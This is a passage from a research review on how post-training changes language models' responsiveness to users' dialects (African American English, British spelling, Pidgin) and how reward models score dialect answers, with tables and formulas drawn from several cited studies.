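| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Tülu-2-7B | – | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| Tülu-2-13B | – | 0.073 | 0.045 |
| Tülu-3-8B | – | 0.130 | 0.085 |
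| Zephyr-7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 |

The table also shows that the effect of SFT depends heavily on the training recipe. SFT halved spelling convergence in OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-3.1-32B but hardly changed it in OLMo-3-7B. The token limit and random seeds had little effect on the results. Most post-trained replies hit the 400-token limit, but when Kou and colleagues reran six checkpoints with a limit of 1,024, no ratio moved by more than 0.006. Changes were equally small when they reran four lineages with new random seeds.

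For 12 further families, including Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek models, the researchers compared the base model with the final release. Convergence to casual SAE fell in all 12, and convergence to British spelling fell in nine. In the other three, Falcon3-7B, Yi-1.5-9B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, convergence to British spelling started low and rose slightly. AAE ended at 0.001 or below in every family. The base version of IBM's Granite 3.3 scored 0.092 for AAE and 0.136 for Singlish, far above the other base models, but the released version scored 0.001 and 0.003. In that family, post-training seems to have removed a tendency to reply in the user's dialect.

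Kou and colleagues also sent 100 of the requests to five deployed chatbots in October 2026. Three were American (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.3-chat) and two were Chinese (Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Their AAE scores ranged from −0.003 to 0.009, and their casual SAE scores were at most 0.053. Scores for British spelling were higher, at 0.089 for Gemini and between 0.187 and 0.207 for the other four, about the level of the open base models. Each chatbot answered each request only once, so small differences between them may be noise.

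The results for Nigerian Pidgin were surprising. GPT-5.3-chat reproduced 12% of the difference, Claude 15%, Gemini 19%, DeepSeek 39% and Kimi 50%, while no post-trained checkpoint in the ten open lineages exceeded 5%. Pidgin is as stigmatised as AAE in the study's ranking, so low prestige alone does not determine how a chatbot answers, and post-training need not lead to standard English replies for every stigmatised variety. The chatbots may respond this way because developers train them to reply in the user's language, and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole, differs enough from English for a model to treat it as a separate language. AAE is much closer to SAE, so it would count as English and get the usual standard reply. Nobody has tested this explanation.

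### How the prompt changes what the base model writes

Kou and colleagues tried three formats. The first two were the chat template and a transcript that began "The following is a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant". In the third, the base model simply continued the user's text.

The choice of format matters most for AAE that people wrote. The researchers tested five lineages, four of which have an open base model, on the 225 translated AAE tweets.

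| Convergence to human-written AAE | Base, transcript | Base, continuation | Base, chat template | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.003 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.062 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The apparent effect of SFT on OLMo-2-7B depends on the prompt format, even though both formats test the same base and SFT weights. With the chat template, the rate of answering AAE in AAE falls from 15% to under 1% after SFT. With the transcript format, the base model seems to answer in standard English already, so SFT appears to change nothing.

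Kou and colleagues set two conditions in advance for concluding that post-training standardises replies to human-written AAE. Convergence had to be close to zero after DPO and lower than in the base model under all three formats. All five lineages met the first condition. Only OLMo-2-13B, of the four lineages with a base model, met the second, and its base model's score under the transcript format was just 0.003 above the score after DPO.

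The results probably differ between formats because each format gives the model a different role. When a base model continues a tweet, it writes as the tweet's author, who uses AAE. In the transcript, it writes as a different speaker, who is described as a helpful assistant. Web text probably contains many helpful answers in standard English, such as help pages and published advice, and few in AAE. If so, the model learned in pretraining to associate assistants with standard English, and the transcript only triggers that association.

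Results from the chat template are harder to interpret. The tuned checkpoints use the same template, but a base model may never have seen its markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted this way. The OLMo base models evidently wrote text the detectors could read, but they may have ignored the markers and continued the user's message, in which case the 15% doesn't measure how they reply to a user.

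Under the chat template, OLMo-2-7B's base version scored 0.150 on the tweets but only 0.017 on the 287 constructed requests. The rule-based AAE may have been too unlike real AAE for the model to continue it. Even base models also tend to answer a request for advice, whereas they tend to follow a tweet with another tweet. Either way, the low scores on constructed requests could understate how much AAE base models produce in response to real AAE.

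Studies of other behaviours have the same problem and suggest better designs. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in eight pairs of base and tuned models. Asked about themselves in plain text, the base models gave disclaimers 12% of the time and the tuned models 36%. Adding the chat template to the tuned models raised this to 53%. Training therefore added about 24 points with the format fixed, and the template added 17 with the weights fixed. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) goes further and runs both kinds of model in both formats. Kou and colleagues ran their tuned checkpoints only in the chat template, so they did not test how a tuned model answers AAE in the plain transcript. If it wrote as little AAE there as the base model does, training would have made no visible difference to the assistant's dialect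 in that format.

A comparable dispute concerns sycophancy, the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Different researchers had traced it to pretraining, SFT and preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of the prompting problem by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probabilities of the answer letters. It tested 13 checkpoints, including all four stages of OLMo-2-7B, and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted toward a wrong answer that someone in the prompt endorsed. Giving up an answer after the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. The two behaviours look much alike in a finished chatbot. Continuing a text in AAE and answering a person in AAE may also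 be two distinct behaviours.

For AAE, whether post-training introduces the default to standard English depends on what "default" means. The claim holds if it means that the model no longer continues in whatever variety it reads, because base models continue real tweets in AAE to some extent and post-trained models almost never do. The claim largely fails if it means that the model writes standard English when it speaks as an assistant, because base models already do so once a transcript gives them that role. Post-training would then be making an existing behavior of the base model permanent.

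The case against post-training is stronger for spelling and casual language. DPO reduced convergence to both with the template held fixed, so the choice of format for the base model cannot explain those declines. The evidence on SFT is mixed. Kou and colleagues ran the base models of six lineages in all three formats. In three of the six, spelling convergence fell from base to SFT under every format, as did convergence to casual SAE.

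### Where the prestige gap comes from

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main runs. They defined the split as the average convergence to British spelling, casual SAE and formal SAE minus the average convergence to the stigmatised varieties. Their most important prediction was that preference training would widen the split more than SFT. This would happen if the people or models comparing answers favour British spelling and formal prose but mark down dialect grammar.

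The prediction failed. In OLMo-2-7B the split shrank from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. It shrank from the first available checkpoint to DPO in all ten lineages. In all seven lineages with a base model, more of the decline came during SFT than during DPO. That last finding is less secure because, when the researchers counted features per 100 words, SFT had the larger effect in only five of the seven. By that measure, most of the decline in OLMo-2-7B came during DPO (0.109 in the base model, 0.093 after SFT, 0.030 after DPO). The size of the SFT step also depends on the format used for the base model.

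The split shrank because post-training reduced convergence to British spelling and casual writing. Convergence to AAE was already near zero in most base models under the transcript format and could not fall much further. The smaller split is therefore not evidence that post-training made models fairer to dialect speakers. Replies this uniform can also hide a preference in the training signal, which the matching bonus is designed to detect.

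Post-training lowered the convergence scores, but the ranking of the varieties was already present in most base models. Kou and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each variety's prestige and the model's convergence to it, which is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. For OLMo-2-7B, the correlation was 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after DPO, and most other models had one of these two values at every stage. The base version of Granite, which answered in AAE and Singlish unusually often, was again an exception, with a correlation of only 0.034.

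This ranking is weak evidence of sensitivity to social prestige. The study measures convergence to British and Australian English mainly through spelling, and convergence to AAE through grammar and a few words. Spelling "colour" with a "u" changes only one word, while double negation changes the structure of the sentence. A model could reproduce spelling more readily for that reason and show the same ranking without any sensitivity to status. With so few varieties, the correlation can also take only a few values, which explains why the same two values keep appearing. A better test would compare prestigious and stigmatised varieties on the same type of feature.

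Another prediction was that post-training would make models answer dialect users more formally than equally casual SAE users, as people sometimes do to keep their distance. Kou and colleagues found little sign of this when they scored formality with a classifier that had agreed with their panel on 12 of 15 pairs of replies. After SFT, replies to dialect were more formal in only 2 of 24 comparisons. After DPO, they were slightly less formal in 19 of 24. For AAE in OLMo-2-7B, the difference was 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for most readers to notice.

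### Writing AAE on request

A model might answer in standard English because it can no longer write anything else. To check, Kou and colleagues told the model that the user writes in African American English (AAE) and instructed it to reply in the same variety. They then compared how often each AAE feature appeared in the replies and in real AAE tweets. A score of 1 means that every feature appeared in the replies at least as often as in the tweets.

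OLMo-2-7B after DPO scored 0.567 with the instruction and 0.009 without it. Tülu-3-8B scored 0.588 and 0.009, and OLMo-3-7B scored 0.411 and 0.015. Singlish scores were lower, between 0.251 and 0.391 on request. The researchers had already reduced the request scores to allow for detector errors. The detectors were also more reliable on requested replies, where the panel agreed with them on 28 of 30, than on ordinary ones.

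Much of the ability to write AAE therefore survives post-training, though unevenly. The researchers had predicted that models would produce at least 70% of the features at half their authentic rate or more. After correction for detector errors, OLMo-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B reached that rate for three of the five AAE features, and OLMo-3-7B for only two. Tweets are also an odd benchmark for an assistant's advice, because an AAE speaker might use fewer of these features when explaining how to handle a boss. The scores don't measure quality either, since a reply could use "finna" and "y'all" at authentic rates and still sound like a parody, as some of the imitations in the Berkeley study did to their readers.

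AAE speakers who want a reply in AAE have to ask for it by name, while British users can get more British spelling by asking only for a matching style. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo-2-7B only to match the user's style and register, its convergence ratio rose from 0.001 to 0.003 for AAE and from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling. Describing the model as an assistant from the African American community raised the AAE ratio to 0.008.

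### Why other studies find that chatbots imitate their users

Other research measures convergence in general style and at first seems to contradict these results. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) draws conversations from everyday dialogues written by English learners, film scripts and American radio interviews. Sixteen Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, half of them base models and half their tuned counterparts, replaced one of the two speakers from the sixth turn on. The researchers compared each new turn with the one before it and used the original speaker's words as a human baseline.

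One of their measures looks at function words, the small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions. For each class of words, it compares the frequency $a$ in the new turn with the frequency $b$ in the previous turn:

$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

The score is 1 when the two frequencies are equal. In the everyday dialogues, human speakers averaged 0.538 across the nine classes, and randomly chosen turns averaged 0.505. The largest Gemma base model scored 0.566, above the humans, and its tuned version scored 0.493, below the random turns. The gap between the two models was wider in the film scripts (0.594 against 0.465) but almost disappeared in the radio interviews (0.526 against 0.519).

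Tuned models mostly converged less on other measures too. In the everyday dialogues, 69% of the words from the largest Gemma base model had not appeared in the previous turn, compared with 76% for both the tuned version and the humans. The exception was proper nouns, which the tuned version repeated from the previous turn more than three times as often as the base model did.

This broadly agrees with Kou and colleagues that tuned models respond less to the style of their input. Blevins and colleagues also suggest why. The largest tuned Gemma model used conjunctions more often than its base version or the human speakers did, whatever the other person had written. A model with a strong style of its own will match other people less, even if it has no bias against their way of writing. But the comparison covers all of post-training at once, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of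 preference training.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The data come from WildChat, a collection of about one million conversations whose users agreed to share them, with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 on the other side. The measure asks how much more likely a reply is to contain a type of word if the previous message contained it:

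$$\text{Conv} = P(\text{reply has it} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has it})$$

For function words in English, ChatGPT's convergence score was 0.068. Its users scored 0.035, about the same as people in everyday dialogues with each other (0.036). For nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the seven other languages tested. Blevins concludes that chatbots converge too much by human standards.

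The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. A tuned model can converge less than its base model and still converge more than a person would. The second study has no base model for comparison, and Blevins leaves the role of post-training to future work. The noun scores also reflect the chatbot's task of answering users. The 100 nouns in the English test include "code", "file", "function" and "error", and a useful answer about an error in a file will normally mention both. Users who reply to a long answer have less reason to repeat its vocabulary.

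Neither measure is very sensitive to dialect. "Your sister, who keep dragging you" and "your sister, who keeps dragging you" contain the same function words. "Y'all" and "you" both count as pronouns, and "ain't" and "isn't" both count as negation. "Colour" and "color" are not function words. Dropping "is" would lower the count of auxiliary verbs, but so would many sentences that have nothing to do with AAE. A chatbot could repeat its user's nouns and match the user's rate of negation while answering every AAE message entirely in SAE.

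Kou and colleagues tried both kinds of function-word measure on the replies from OLMo-2-7B and found that the values differed by less than 0.04 between varieties and stages. They take this as a reason to prefer their own convergence ratio. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it used the base model in the transcript format, where the convergence ratio for AAE was also 0.001 both before post-training and after DPO. The better argument is that a measure has to count dialect features to detect them.

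## How tuned models write compared with their base models

In the experiment by Kou and colleagues, DPO also made models less responsive to casual Standard American English (SAE). If post-training narrows a model's range even within standard English, dialect features could disappear as part of that narrowing, without any preference against the people who use them. Several groups have compared the writing of base and tuned models, but none tested non-standard dialects.

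### A denser, noun-heavy style

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, television scripts and transcribed speech. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and both the base and "Instruct" versions of two sizes of Llama 3. Meta had post-trained the Instruct versions. All six models gave usable answers for 8,290 of the texts.

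A program then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to tell registers apart. The table gives some of their rates as percentages of the human rate.

| Feature | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| "That" clauses as subject ("the dog that bit me") | 68% | 173% | 263% |
| Phrasal coordination ("nouns and verbs") | 97% | 170% | 194% |
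| Nominalizations ("development") | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Contractions | 129% | 139% | 60% |
| Discourse particles (an opening "well" or "anyway") | 140% | 91% | 60% |
| Second-person pronouns | 110% | 81% | 52% |
| "Because" | 105% | 38% | 20% |

Present participial clauses, which add a second action with an "-ing" verb, rose most in the tuned models. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Nominalizations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, pack information into fewer clauses. The smaller Llama models wrote in much the same style as the larger ones, so size explains little of the difference.

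"Formal" describes this style only roughly, since Llama 3 70B Instruct used contractions more often than people and slightly more often than its base model. The base models' writing also differed from people's. A classifier that could combine features in complex ways told base Llama text from human text about 93% of the time, nearly as well as it did for the tuned versions. A simpler classifier, which only added up the features, was right about 75% of the time for the base models and more than 90% for the tuned ones.

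Vocabulary changed too. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, and Llama 3 8B Instruct used the British spellings "analyse" and "characterise" at just over 1% of the human rate. Neither spelling is among the ten words that its base model underused most. But "y'all" is among the ten for the 70B base model, which used it at about 5% of the human rate. This again suggests that post-training is not the only reason models write so little dialect. One document can skew the count for a single word. One base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document.

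*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports a similar continuation test on 16 models with British English and Czech texts. In English, most models moved from an involved, interactive style toward an informational one, although some reproduced the original style very closely. Part of such a shift can come from the texts, since the second halves of the human texts were also more informational than the first halves. The prompts also differed. Base models continued the text without an instruction, while tuned models needed one because they otherwise tended to summarise or evaluate the text.

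Tuned models' writing is easier to detect as AI-written than base models' writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models the same human-written openings and kept only continuations close in length to the human originals. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

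### Variety from one text to the next

A recognisable style can still vary a good deal, so variety needs its own measure. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, gave models headlines from the New York Times and the first three words of each article, and had them write the opening paragraph. They compared base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral) with newer tuned ones (GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and a later Mistral). A hand-built computer grammar of English labelled the constructions in every sentence, and the researchers calculated the Shannon index of the labels:

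$$H' = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i$$

$S$ is the number of different constructions and $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$. A text with two constructions scores 0.69 if it uses them equally often and 0.33 if it uses one 90% of the time.

The journalists used the widest range of constructions, and their scores hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models scored lower than the older ones. The researchers also classified words by their grammatical behaviour, such as whether a verb takes an object. On this measure, the older models were more varied than the journalists, and the drop from older to newer models was larger than for constructions.

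The clearest change is in sentence length. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' writing, 35% to 39% of the older models' and 1% to 4% of the newer models'. Fragments fell from at least 10% in the older models to 2% in the newer ones. GPT-4o also produced very few quotations, which is where everyday speech normally appears in a newspaper article.

These figures can't show what post-training did, because the two groups of models also differ in size, pretraining data and prompt. The newer models were instructed to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences, and that alone could discourage fragments. Even the closest match, between an older Mistral 7B base model and a newer tuned one, has this problem (short sentences fell from 38% to 4%). The method would also work poorly for dialect. Its grammar rejects sentences that break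 its rules, so "We better than before" might get no analysis or the wrong one.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Narrative Flattening* by following one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its four checkpoints. They used 3,023 stories from The New Yorker, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points and had every checkpoint write five continuations from each cut. A separate model converted the continuations into lists of numbers that represent style, and the researchers measured how much these varied across stories.

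For the New Yorker stories, the base model's style varied 6.03 times as much as the human authors'. The figure fell to 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after DPO, and was 0.52 after RLVR. The base model is a poor target, since a variance six times the human level probably includes a lot of erratic writing. A classifier also found conflict in 47% of its sentences, compared with about 20% of the human ones. Post-training overcorrected this, to 7.5% in the final model.

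The result closest to the dialect question is that the final model wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing a New Yorker story or an amateur's, much as chatbots give AAE and SAE writers the same standard English. Li and colleagues measured the difference in style between pairs of the three sources with a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The largest distance between the human sources was 0.61, while the largest between the model's continuations of the same stories was 0.01.

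Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the stories felt flat. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned checkpoints received an instruction in the chat template. This difference in format could explain some of the change from the base model to SFT, but not the drop from 0.84 to 0.49 during DPO.

### Disagreement about the stage responsible

Earlier studies had traced the loss of variety to SFT, DPO or reward-based training, depending on the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suspected that the training data mattered more than the method. They compared versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 trained through the same sequence of stages on different data. The Think version learned to reason at length before answering, from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct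 version learned to answer directly, from a broader mix of sources.

Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks. The main measure was the average distance in meaning between these answers:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers (16), and $e_i$ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of answer $i$. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so 16 answers with the same meaning would score about zero. The table gives these results, and two from Li and colleagues, as the share of the base model's variety that remained after each stage.

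| Type of variety | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, 16 answers to one prompt | OLMo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Meaning, 16 answers to one prompt | OLMo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Style, across different stories | OLMo 32B | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Style, continuations of one story | OLMo 32B | 83% | 37–43% | 37–43% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during SFT, while Instruct lost much more during DPO. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. This second round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, so SFT does not always reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, though retraining a model that had already narrowed may also have helped.

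The two rows for OLMo 32B come from the same checkpoints but show the largest loss of variety at different stages. Across different stories, most of the variety disappeared between the base model and SFT, where the format also changed. Across several continuations of one story, most of it disappeared during DPO. The stage with the largest loss can therefore depend on whether a study compares replies to many prompts or repeated replies to one.

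Post-training evidently makes models more alike in some aspects of style and less alike in others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the post-trained checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and found that many of each model's habits, such as stock openings and closings, became pronounced during SFT. DPO then brought the two models' answers closer in meaning, reducing the distance between them from 0.252 to 0.172. By the end of RLVR, the models differed more in their openings, closings and use of headers, and less in how densely they used lists.

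In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, Think's wording became more varied on a story-writing task. Its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This seems to contradict Gude and colleagues' findings, but they counted grammatical types of words across a whole collection, and a model can use many different words of the same few types.

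Some of the lost variety was also undesirable. On a programming test, less than 10% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, so most of it came from the tuned models making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the tuned models' were more alike. Models trained with verifiable rewards alone, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

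### When a narrower style is a bias against a dialect

A model that answers everyone in the same formal SAE has a narrow style, but that alone does not penalise AAE speakers. Formal SAE may suit the task, for instance when someone writes in AAE to ask for a letter to a landlord. To demonstrate a penalty, a study would have to show that training lowers the probability of a casual AAE reply more than that of an equally casual SAE one.

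A model that treats everyone the same way can still affect some groups more than others. In the fiction study, the share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity was lower in the final model's continuations than in the originals. The drop was about 21 percentage points for The New Yorker and six or seven points for the other two sources. It was largest for The New Yorker because that magazine's writing was furthest from the model's default. Similarly, a standard English reply is further from an AAE speaker's writing than from an SAE speaker's, even if the model ignores who is asking. How much this difference matters depends on what speakers want from the reply.

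General measures of variety also barely register the loss of a rare dialect. If one in every 100 replies from a base model is in AAE and post-training removes them all, the average distance between replies would hardly change, because only about 2% of pairs of replies included one in AAE. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for opinions, since their measures detect that answers have narrowed but not which perspectives have gone. A model could also lose most of its variety without losing any AAE, if it had never answered in AAE. Most of the base models that Kou and colleagues tested almost never answered in AAE when they wrote as assistants, so a general narrowing of style explains the decline in casual language and British spelling better than it explains the absence of AAE.

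## What reward models and preference updates favour

Chatbots write so little AAE after post-training that their replies are poor evidence of whether training rewards or penalises it. Researchers have therefore tested the training signal directly, using AAE answers they prepared themselves.

### How reward models score AAE answers

Mire and colleagues tested 17 open reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve were separate scoring models, and five were chat models trained with DPO, which have an implicit reward. The texts came from RewardBench, a benchmark in which every request has a better and a worse answer. People judged some of these pairs, while in others a stronger model's answer counts as the better one. They removed items with computer code, because translating a programming keyword would break the program. They then used VALUE and PhonATe to make AAE versions of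 the remaining 1,843 requests and both answers to each.

The first test measured how often each model gave the better answer the higher score. In SAE, the models were right 70% to 89% of the time. In AAE, all 17 did worse, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Because both answers in a pair were in the same variety, the drop means that the models were slightly worse at telling good answers from bad ones when everything was in AAE, not that they preferred SAE.

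Some of the errors look serious. Given the request "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored "1234" above a refusal, although it had preferred the refusal in SAE. Another favoured a refusal when the user only wanted to "kill the lights" in a room. But the translation probably caused some of the errors. The correct answer to a division problem, "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5", became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which barely states a result. Other answers contained "uploat" for "upload" and "ufenize" for "euthanize", spellings that few AAE speakers would write. If the translation rules damage the better answer more than the worse one, accuracy will fall even for a reward model that has no difficulty with AAE.

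In the next test, Mire and colleagues compared the models' scores for SAE answers and for AAE versions of the same answers. They report the gap as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They also kept the request in one dialect and changed only the dialect of the answer, to see whether the models score an answer higher when it matches the user's dialect. Finally, they compared the scores of 2,365 AAE texts written by people, mostly tweets, with the scores of human translations into SAE.

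| Comparison | Source of the AAE | *d* (positive favours SAE) | Models favouring SAE | Models favouring AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answers and their AAE versions | Rules | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 |
| The same, after an AAE request | Rules | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 |
| The same, after an SAE request | Rules | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 | 0 |
| Human-written texts, with no request | AAE speakers | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 |

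On the rule-based texts, every reward model scored AAE lower than SAE, and the user's dialect made little difference. The average penalty for an AAE answer was 0.62 after an SAE request and 0.57 after an AAE one. Training a chatbot with any of these models would therefore reward it for answering AAE speakers in SAE, if real AAE answers score the same as the rule-based ones.

### Why human-written AAE gives a different result

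The last row of the table casts doubt on that condition. Nine models favoured the originals written by AAE speakers, six favoured the SAE translations and two had no clear preference. The average *d* was −0.07, slightly in favour of AAE. If the reward models penalised AAE grammar itself, they should have penalised these originals too.

Mire and colleagues reply that these texts are poorly suited to the test because they come with an empty prompt instead of a request. Tweets also differ in subject and style from the model-written answers in preference datasets. These are good reasons to expect unreliable scores, but weaker reasons to expect a penalty to disappear, because the prompt was just as empty for the SAE translations.

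The three strongest preferences for AAE (*d* of −0.44, −0.49 and −0.65) all came from models trained with DPO, whose implicit rewards may behave oddly on text so unlike their training data. However, the penalty against AAE does not reappear when all five DPO models are left out. Of the twelve separate reward models, five favoured SAE, five favoured AAE and two favoured neither.

The researchers also checked whether texts with more AAE got lower scores. They used a dialect classifier, which estimates from word use how likely a text is to be AAE. Among the human-written texts, this estimate correlated negatively with the score for nine models and positively for eight. Mire and colleagues regard this as partly bridging the gap between their two datasets, but the split is nearly even. The correlation also compares different texts, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of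 topic and tone.

The same classifier gives another reason to doubt the large penalties. It assigned an average AAE probability of 0.39 to the human-written AAE tweets, 0.19 to their SAE translations, and only 0.10 to the rule-based AAE answers. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may underestimate AAE in long, formal answers. Still, the rule-based answers received much larger penalties despite their weaker AAE signal, which suggests that something besides AAE lowered their reward scores.

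One possible explanation is that reward models penalise unfamiliar style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that they are sensitive to the writing style of particular model families, and warns that training may therefore favour "familiar" phrasing over quality. Rules that turn "interpret" into "intuprite" make a typical chatbot answer unlike anything in a preference dataset, whereas tweets don't have a chatbot's style to begin with. This would explain both the large penalty on RewardBench and the mixed result on tweets without any specific bias against AAE, but nobody has tested it.

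Adding an equal number of random misspellings to the SAE answers would show how much of the penalty comes from odd spelling, and rewriting them in casual SAE would show how much comes from register. Mire and colleagues did neither. They recommend collecting requests and answers written by AAE speakers, which would avoid awkward translations.

Reward models are trained on very little AAE. Mire and colleagues ran the classifier on public preference datasets used to train 13 of the models. The average AAE probability in each model's data was between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as in RewardBench's original standard answers (0.06). Scores for AAE answers are therefore largely extrapolated from other kinds of text, which fits the lower accuracy and the disagreement between models on human-written AAE.

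### Reward models that see the question in AAE

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of the question and left the answer as it was. The study covers ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in SAE and AAE. For each problem, Yang attached the same correct answer to both versions and calculated

$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{SAE}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

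Here $x_{\text{SAE}}$ and $x_{\text{AAE}}$ are the two versions of the problem and $y$ is the answer. A positive value means the answer scored higher after the SAE version.

Eight of the ten models had an average gap clearly different from zero, with five favouring SAE questions and three favouring AAE questions. The direction also depended on the task, in every model according to Yang. Averaged over all ten models, the gap was +0.43 for algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. All four effects were small, with a *d* of at most 0.25 in either direction.

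These gaps may not affect training at all. As with DPO's implicit reward, only differences between answers to the same request are meaningful. If a reward model added a constant to its score for every answer to the SAE question, its preferences between those answers would stay the same, but Yang's gap would include the constant. Reinforcement learning also usually compares answers to the same request, and when it does, a constant they all share has little effect. A gap would be harmful if it changed which answer the reward model prefers, but a test with one answer per question cannot detect that.

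A comparison between two of the reward models in Yang's study suggests that their preferences depend on the starting model. The Allen Institute for AI built one from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the other from the tuned version. The average gap was +0.41 for the first and −0.19 for the second. This is only one pair of models, and the unknown constant is a problem here too.

Yang also scored single tokens, with no surrounding text, as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens were found only in the dialect versions of a text collection, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the SAE versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Tokens found only in AAE scored higher on average, with a *d* of 0.24, and they scored higher in nine of the ten models. Yang concludes that the models do not penalise dialect words as such, and that any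 penalty must come from context.

The token test is weak evidence because the two sets of words differ in meaning. "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model could score it low for that reason alone. The result still counts against the simple theory that reward models give low scores to anything that looks like dialect.

### What the matching bonus measures

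Dialect answers may score badly for everyone because they are unusual or because a rule produced them clumsily. Kou and colleagues designed the matching bonus to measure something narrower, namely whether a training stage treats a dialect reply differently when the user writes in that dialect. They start from the change in a reply's probability:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

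Here $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the model before and after the training stage, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The formula is DPO's implicit reward averaged over tokens, without the factor $\beta$. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 were trained with a version of DPO that also averages over tokens, so for them the formula corresponds exactly to the score inside the training loss. For the other models, it only describes how the probabilities changed.

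For each request, Kou and colleagues took the SFT model's reply to the SAE version ($y_{\text{std}}$) and used rules to turn it into variety $v$ ($y_v$). They then scored both replies after both versions of the request, $x_v$ and $x_{\text{SAE}}$:

$$a(x) = u(x,y_v) - u(x,y_{\text{std}}), \qquad \text{MB}_v = a(x_v) - a(x_{\text{SAE}})$$

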